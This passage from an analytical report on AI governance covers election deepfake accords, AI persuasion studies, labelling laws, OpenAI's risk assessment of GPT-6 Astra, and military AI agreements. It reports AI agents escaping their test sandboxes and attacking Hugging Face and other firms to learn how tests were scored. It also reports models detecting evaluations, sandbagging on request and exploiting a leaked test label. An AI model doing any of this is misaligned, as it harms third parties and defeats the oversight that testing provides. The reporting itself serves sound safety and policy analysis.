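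That February, twenty technology companies signed an accord on the subject at the Munich Security Conference. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X, and several more joined later. The image generator Midjourney was a notable absence. The companies made eight commitments:

1. develop tools to label or identify AI content;
2. assess the risks of their own models;
3. look for deceptive election content on their platforms;
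4. respond to it appropriately;
5. share what they learned with one another;
6. tell the public about their policies;
7. consult academics and civic groups;
8. support public education.

The accord covered fake audio, video and images that depicted candidates or election officials, or that gave false information about how to vote. It did not cover text, so most of what OpenAI has since caught would fall outside it. The companies did not promise to remove anything, and they wrote the accord only for the 2024 elections.

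In February 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the companies had done. It relied largely on their own public statements, because the accord had no independent monitor and set no measurable targets. Many companies had taken some steps, such as adopting technical standards for recording how an image was made, but their reporting was uneven and outsiders could rarely tell whether the steps worked. No AI fake is known to have decided a major election in 2024. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. The accord might have contributed to this, but people trying to mislead voters might also have had little interest in AI because they could do it just as well with old photographs.

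The Brennan Center has since tested the companies' products. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in tests between February and August 2026. However, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, and in follow-up tests in October, leading models would still produce fake election images. Both problems remained unsolved two years after the companies promised to work on them.

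Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance will not be enough, because managing these risks is a collective action problem. As with DNA screening, a strict company can lose customers to a more lenient one. They want governments to coordinate minimum standards for everyone.

### How states behave

The countries whose cooperation matters most have all run covert influence operations. Russia and China deny theirs, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that they recognise some norm against them. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had secretly used false accounts posing as Filipinos, from the spring of 2020, to disparage China's Sinovac Covid-19 vaccine when the Philippines had hardly any other. The military later told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on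 X, and the campaign continued into 2021.

The campaign predates modern chatbots, but a norm against concealment would forbid this kind of conduct. Pentagon officials defended it by telling Reuters that the military used social media to counter malign influence, and that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus. Reciprocity worked against restraint in this case, because officials used China's false claims to excuse the American campaign. In October 2024 The Intercept reported that American special operations forces were looking for technology to create convincing fake people online.

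In 2025 the Trump administration closed most of the offices that tracked foreign influence. It disbanded an FBI task force in February, shut a State Department office in April, cut election security staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA, and later closed the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that this work had led to censorship of Americans.

The closures affected the country's response to foreign operations in the next election. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry in October 2026. When AI videos smeared the Democratic Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico that month, academics and private companies linked the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network. CISA had publicly identified such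 videos in past elections, but this time it did not answer a request for comment, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026). A university's accusation has less diplomatic weight than a government's, and a university can't impose sanctions.

Sanctions haven't ended these operations either. The EU and the United States sanctioned Russia's Social Design Agency in 2023 and 2024 for running Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. Steinfeld's *Welche Rolle spielen Desinformationen vor den US-Midterms?* reports that US officials confirmed both the agency and the campaign were active again before the 2026 midterms.

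### The midterm elections of November 2026

Many foreign operations ran before the vote on 3 November, but they reached few people. X said in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports, citing the security firm Alethea, that Doppelgänger alone produced more than 150,000 posts on X. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another.

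UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026) summarises the monitoring company Cyabra's analysis of about 274,000 posts on six races. About one post in nine showed signs of coming from a false or coordinated account, though Cyabra could not determine where the networks came from. Real users accounted for 99.8% of all views on X, so the problem looks much smaller when measured by views than by posts.

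The most expensive AI deception came from American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed Talarico defacing a Bible. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that much of the AI content in circulation carried no disclosure of how it was made. A norm against covert foreign operations would not have affected these advertisements, because American groups openly paid for them.

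El-Sayed and Talarico both won in an election that went heavily to the Democrats, but each might have won by more without the advertisements. Researchers and campaign strategists thought many of the scenes were too absurd to believe. CNA's experts warned that some foreign interference may not have come to light. One of them, Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought it was too early to say whether the companies' safeguards had worked, because researchers depend on those companies for data. He was more worried that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, an effect that election results don't measure.

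### Persuasion in experiments and in the field

These operations have had little reach, although there is strong evidence that AI can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text message conversation with a randomly assigned AI model or human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could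 win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI still beat the debaters by about four points after they had practised against it and could see what it would have written in their place. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with a debater's 54. It also made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, which suggests that voters may not recognise a dishonest chatbot.

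The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations.

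A covert operation also lacks most of the experiment's advantages. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger 15 minutes of their attention, and no opponent argued the other side. A Russian operator first has to get someone to reply. If one voter in a hundred held such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale, shrinking to about 0.02 several months later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

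That could change if AI gets better access to people. Political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, including Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to commercial chatbots every week, so whoever controls what those chatbots say about politics would already have an audience. Repeated conversations might also keep the effect from fading, but nobody has tested this properly yet. For now, the evidence supports limiting false accounts and hidden sponsors more than it supports limiting persuasive writing.

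### Labelling laws

The EU and China require AI-generated content to be labelled, a rule that regulators can enforce more easily than a ban on deception. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, companies that offer generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. A later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market more time to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

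The duty to label text is much weaker. It applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article that an Iranian operator polished with ChatGPT and sold to a news site under a false name could therefore legally go unlabelled once an editor had read it. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European army from copying the Pentagon's vaccine campaign.

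China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, require more of platforms. Providers must add a visible or audible label to AI content that could mislead people, and hidden data that identifies its source. Platforms must check uploads for this data. If they find none, but the user declares the content to be AI-made or the platform's software detects signs that it is, they must label it as possible or suspected AI content. The rules also forbid removing the labels. However, they apply to services for the public in China, and the police unit that ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers was posting on foreign platforms.

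Someone who wants to deceive will also try to remove the evidence that AI was used. Two of the operations that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 removed long dashes from their articles because readers associate the dashes with ChatGPT, and one left a garbled sentence behind. Anyone running an open-weight model can usually switch off the marking of its output. Labels are more useful with careless users and with businesses that have something to lose, such as advertising agencies and large platforms. Even when a label remains, it may not weaken the message, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found AI labels to reduce persuasion.

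The United States has no national equivalent. More than half of the states have laws on political deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one of them for violating the constitutional right to free speech. American political campaigns have a stronger claim to that right than foreign governments do, so courts might uphold a rule against hidden foreign sponsors even if they strike down a general ban on political deepfakes.

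The EU already has such a rule for advertising. Since October 2025, every political advertisement has had to name its sponsor, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy any in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That closed one paid route to voters, but the operators of Bogus Bylines reached readers by pitching articles to editors, which advertising law does not regulate.

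## Mandatory risk assessments for AI models

Limits on influence operations apply to people who already have a model. A risk assessment usually comes before the developer releases the model. Companies first made these assessments voluntarily. The European Union and California now require them of the largest developers, and New York will from January 2027.

### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. The rating comes from the company's own procedure for judging dangerous models, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

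The procedure starts by naming a harm. OpenAI considers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreparable. Three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

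Developers might not test for a harm that they leave off their list of risks to assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that this did not excuse the company. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could rate a model safe to release without assessing how much it would help someone run an influence operation.

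Testers next try to measure the most a model can do. They use a version that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to make it do more. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score but warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead.

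OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a widely used browser and operating system, both with strong defences. They gave it a goal and the source code but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break out of the official release. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

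Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

OpenAI then had to compare these results with its thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes existing kinds of attack much easier, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new form of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

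Applying this definition takes judgement. Astra defeated two hardened products in OpenAI's tests, which may or may not count as "many", and Irregular's results suggest that the model does not meet the definition. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, although the label also advertised the new model's capability.

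Safeguards have to deal with both users who want to do harm and models that do harm nobody asked for. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added software that blocks dangerous answers. Even without that software, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it says it then addressed. To catch a model acting on its own, the company uses monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work, but it acknowledges that they may miss something or react too late.

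OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch calls this very vague because the phrase could fit any level of danger. The 2025 framework was firmer about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, however, the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. If the 2025 requirement still applied, OpenAI treated it as a condition for continuing development.

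At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. None of these people has to come from outside the company, whereas an American biosafety committee must have at least two members from outside its institution.

OpenAI chose to release Astra but restrict some of its abilities. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions first, and access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. A developer can evidently release a model and still withhold a dangerous skill from most customers, as long as the model stays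 on the developer's servers and few users get past the safeguards.

The last step is reporting. OpenAI's system card is a public summary of a longer internal report and omits details that might help attackers. The company has revised it several times since the release. On 9 September, for example, it added that the absence of observed failures did not show that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

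### From pledges to laws

Such assessments began as promises that companies made to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House that included testing models before release, and nine more joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promises.

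Article 55 of the EU's AI Act made similar steps compulsory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through society. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, developers must test these models by attacking them as a hostile user might, then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

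A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Meta refused to sign. Under Article 55, a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. It can now also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would turn a rule about conduct into a restriction on the model itself.

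California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before release. They choose their own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments, but the state can now fine a company that ignores its framework. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days) and creates an oversight office. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028.

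The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for audits, but it is not legally binding. According to the Associated Press, the signatories promised internal controls and a board committee as well. The companies are due to have auditors by the end of December, a year before Illinois requires them. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the companies let the auditors see and whether anyone publishes the results.

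| Rule | Who is covered | What they must assess | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed, 16 at first | Severe risks, against thresholds each company sets | The company | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (fines since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks; the code names four | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
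| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage | The company; the state attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large developers, much as in California | Much the same risks as in California | New state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
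| White House accord (September 2026) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic | Their own internal controls | An auditor each company hires | None |

ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese models took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk would cover them but California's law would not. The EU makes no exception for open-weight models of this size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and make the model safe and secure.

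These laws have already changed what OpenAI says it assesses. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. It covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's voluntary framework. It also brings back manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

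### Whether companies have kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They broke each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for each one a company had publicly shown it was taking. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

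The researchers in this study could give credit only for what a company disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that a company left its models unprotected. But the low scores mean that outsiders could not verify a promise the companies had made to the US government. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose how they are meeting them, in a form that others can check.

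Companies did better at publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, though not all were original signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the documents with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified which model capabilities would make them stop development. The scores would be higher under a less demanding standard than that of an industry like aviation. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did.

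A good framework is also of little use if the company doesn't apply it in time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version counted as a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models that year without publishing any assessment against its own framework, although Meta had not committed in it to publishing one.

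Anthropic, which had helped to invent these frameworks, made the most important retreat. In 2023 it pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it removed that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

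OpenAI's 2025 framework already contained a similar exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, determine that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Both policies reflect the same problem as DNA screening, where a company that screens strictly loses business to competitors that do not.

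A law can ease this difficulty by binding the competitors too, but California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its pledge. It allows a large developer to change its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore relies on customers, journalists and politicians to object when a developer weakens its commitments.

### Objections to assessments

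Critics object that companies assess their own models and have billions of dollars at stake in the result. OpenAI had outsiders test Astra, but it chose them and decided what to publish about their findings. Audits and the European Commission's power to conduct its own model evaluations partly answer this objection. But independent testers also make mistakes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which Irregular set up its systems incorrectly and a Meta model gained access to the internet.

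Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI reran tens of thousands of its employees' past coding tasks with newer models. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original work. The true rate could be higher, since a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

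One response is to remove every case in which a model mentioned being tested and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in the full comparison, and about 37% fewer after the removal. This suggests that the suspicions the models expressed had little effect on the comparison, but the check cannot detect the effect of suspicions they did not express.

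A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when researchers told it to. That result doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. Testers can partly guard against hidden abilities by assuming that a model could have correctly answered any question it refused. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and refused many others. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%, above the experts' 80%. This method doesn't help if a model hides its knowledge by giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

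Small developers are exempt from most of the American state rules, because the laws apply only to models that took a great deal of computing power to train, and reserve most duties for companies with large revenues. Lawmakers had reasonable grounds for these limits, since dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models and a start-up with ten employees can't afford the tests that OpenAI ran. But open-weight models, often from companies that these laws don't cover, reach similar hacking ability within months.

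The federal government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that it should include them, and that Congress should make assessments compulsory for open and closed models alike. Opponents reply that assessing open-weight models would be pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Developers should instead assess an open-weight model as though it had no safeguards. OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach. If the company plans to release a model's weights, testers are to retrain the model as an attacker might.

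MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and thinks it could enforce a ban through the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them. This would keep a dangerous model away from most businesses, but would do less to stop a determined attacker who has a copy and his own hardware.

Critics also complain that companies move the thresholds. Anthropic's pledge is one example, and Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because they share no standard. But not every change weakens a framework. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a framework that includes explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, and the company added a new set of capability levels to it in April 2026. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests after noticing that some versions of a model had used a label left in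 the test's software to guess how many answers were right. Fixed thresholds would stop companies from quietly weakening them but would also keep bad tests in use. Requiring companies to publish and justify each change, as California does, is a sensible compromise if someone with authority reads the justifications.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

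Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during Irregular's test and altered another company's internal systems. The model had been on sale for almost a month by the time of the disclosure. MacCarthy adds that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems.

In these cases, the danger came from the tests meant to find dangers before release. Testers remove a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that they were not in use during the test. The assessment also measured the wrong thing, since testing whether a model can hack when instructed to doesn't show whether it will attack something outside the task when the task is too hard.

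OpenAI has since tried to measure this by giving models the hardest problems from the same hacking test and leaving a shortcut through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The company now monitors all Astra agents during training and testing as well as after release.

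According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AISI ran an early version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test, but it looked more dangerous in AISI's. OpenAI had modelled its test on a past incident, so a good result was weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

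New safeguards have not ended the problem either. OpenAI tightened network restrictions over the summer. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got past such restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

As far as anyone has reported, no one at these companies intended an agent to attack an outsider. Norms about how people use AI are limited in such cases, because a norm against hacking gives people reasons not to hack, and the people running these tests already had no wish to attack anyone. They could still have prevented the harm by isolating the tests properly and watching them more closely. OpenAI now uses a version of the hacking test that runs entirely offline.

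Governments could make precautions like these compulsory, and the requirement would still be a norm of conduct. But a company can break such a rule through carelessness, so regulators would have to inspect how it runs its tests, as biosafety officials inspect laboratories. Current rules were written mainly for released models. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, yet OpenAI's framework for complying with the law applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company.

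The duty to report incidents has gaps as well. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell California.

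## Agreements between states on military AI and AI incidents

An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can attack a company in another, and the rules on risk assessment cover little of what armies do with AI. Governments need agreements with each other to address both problems. So far, states have mostly repeated their approach to cyberspace by affirming that existing law applies, listing voluntary norms and setting up ways to talk.

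### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States presented its own Political Declaration. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a commentary on the final text, which Steene helped develop at the Pentagon. The declaration lists ten measures that states should take, such as reviewing whether their military AI complies with the laws of war, having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures apply to payroll software as well as weapons, and they create no new legal obligations.

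The declaration also has no means of verification. It asks states to make their military AI "auditable", but only by their own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks say that it does not ask states to admit outsiders. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. Other governments would therefore have trouble telling whether a state had carried out all ten measures or none.

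By 1 November 2023 the declaration had 32 endorsements. Later that month, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the number at 47. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) considered the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, but warned that the declaration could "die on the vine" without significant American effort.

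The REAIM summits produced separate documents, none of them legally binding.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 or more than 60 (counts differ) | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

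The higher count for The Hague comes from the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and the lower one from RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain endorsed the joint declaration on 5 February. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

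Several delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain free. The document was also more specific than its predecessors. Its 20 principles include clear chains of command, risk assessments and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

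Support at the first two summits came close to Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of UN members, then fell. If it fell because the text became more concrete, the earlier totals overstated how much states agreed on. America's absence could also explain much of the drop, and the figures aren't enough to separate the two causes. The 2026 document was not radical. RSIS notes that it left out three of the five core recommendations of the summits' own expert commission. RSIS also doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

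### What "human control" requires

Most of these documents say in some form that people should remain in control of the use of force. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reviewed 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them military, and found that the military ones use phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "human oversight" without clearly defining adequate control.

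Suppose a drone identifies an object as a tank. A soldier might study the image and approve the strike, watch a screen with ten seconds to cancel it, or have launched the drone that morning with instructions to attack any tank it found in a given area. A person is involved in all three cases, but the soldier chooses the target only in the first. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of a fully autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where.

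Approval can also become a formality, because people under pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendation. The Political Declaration asks states to train their personnel against this "automation bias", but a short course might make some officers less careful. Sweijs and Romansky cite a study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in which people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, while those with a little more knowledge were prone to trust it too much. The bias levelled off only among the most knowledgeable.

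Verifying human control from outside is harder still. Sweijs and Romansky point out that a weapon with AI can look the same as one without it, can switch between operating with and without AI, and can receive new software after an inspector has left. Even after an attack, outsiders may not be able to tell what the software did. For example, they still dispute how far Israeli systems such as Lavender determined the choice of targets in Gaza.

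### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

States have agreed most easily on human control where they already wanted it. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The same promise was in the first version of the Political Declaration but not in the final text. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

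On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither can verify that the other complies, but neither gave up much, since a leader with nuclear weapons already has strong reasons not to let software fire them. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could still make that decision based on an AI system's interpretation of radar data.

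President Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further two years later, when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding in two ways in a television interview on 20 November: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

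A promise that humans will make every military decision would cover a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to approve each shot could be fatal. A promise limited to major operations would leave out most of the tasks for which armies want autonomy. A commander could also keep that narrower promise by personally ordering the launch of a thousand drones that then chose their own targets.

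VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding, so no text settles which version the two leaders meant. Other governments can also cite a published text, as they could with China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking. Without one, Beijing could reply that it never agreed to whatever Washington accused it of. Washington would also struggle to detect a breach, because an attack ordered by software would look much like one ordered by a general. Because of these problems, sanctions and reciprocity can do little to enforce the understanding.

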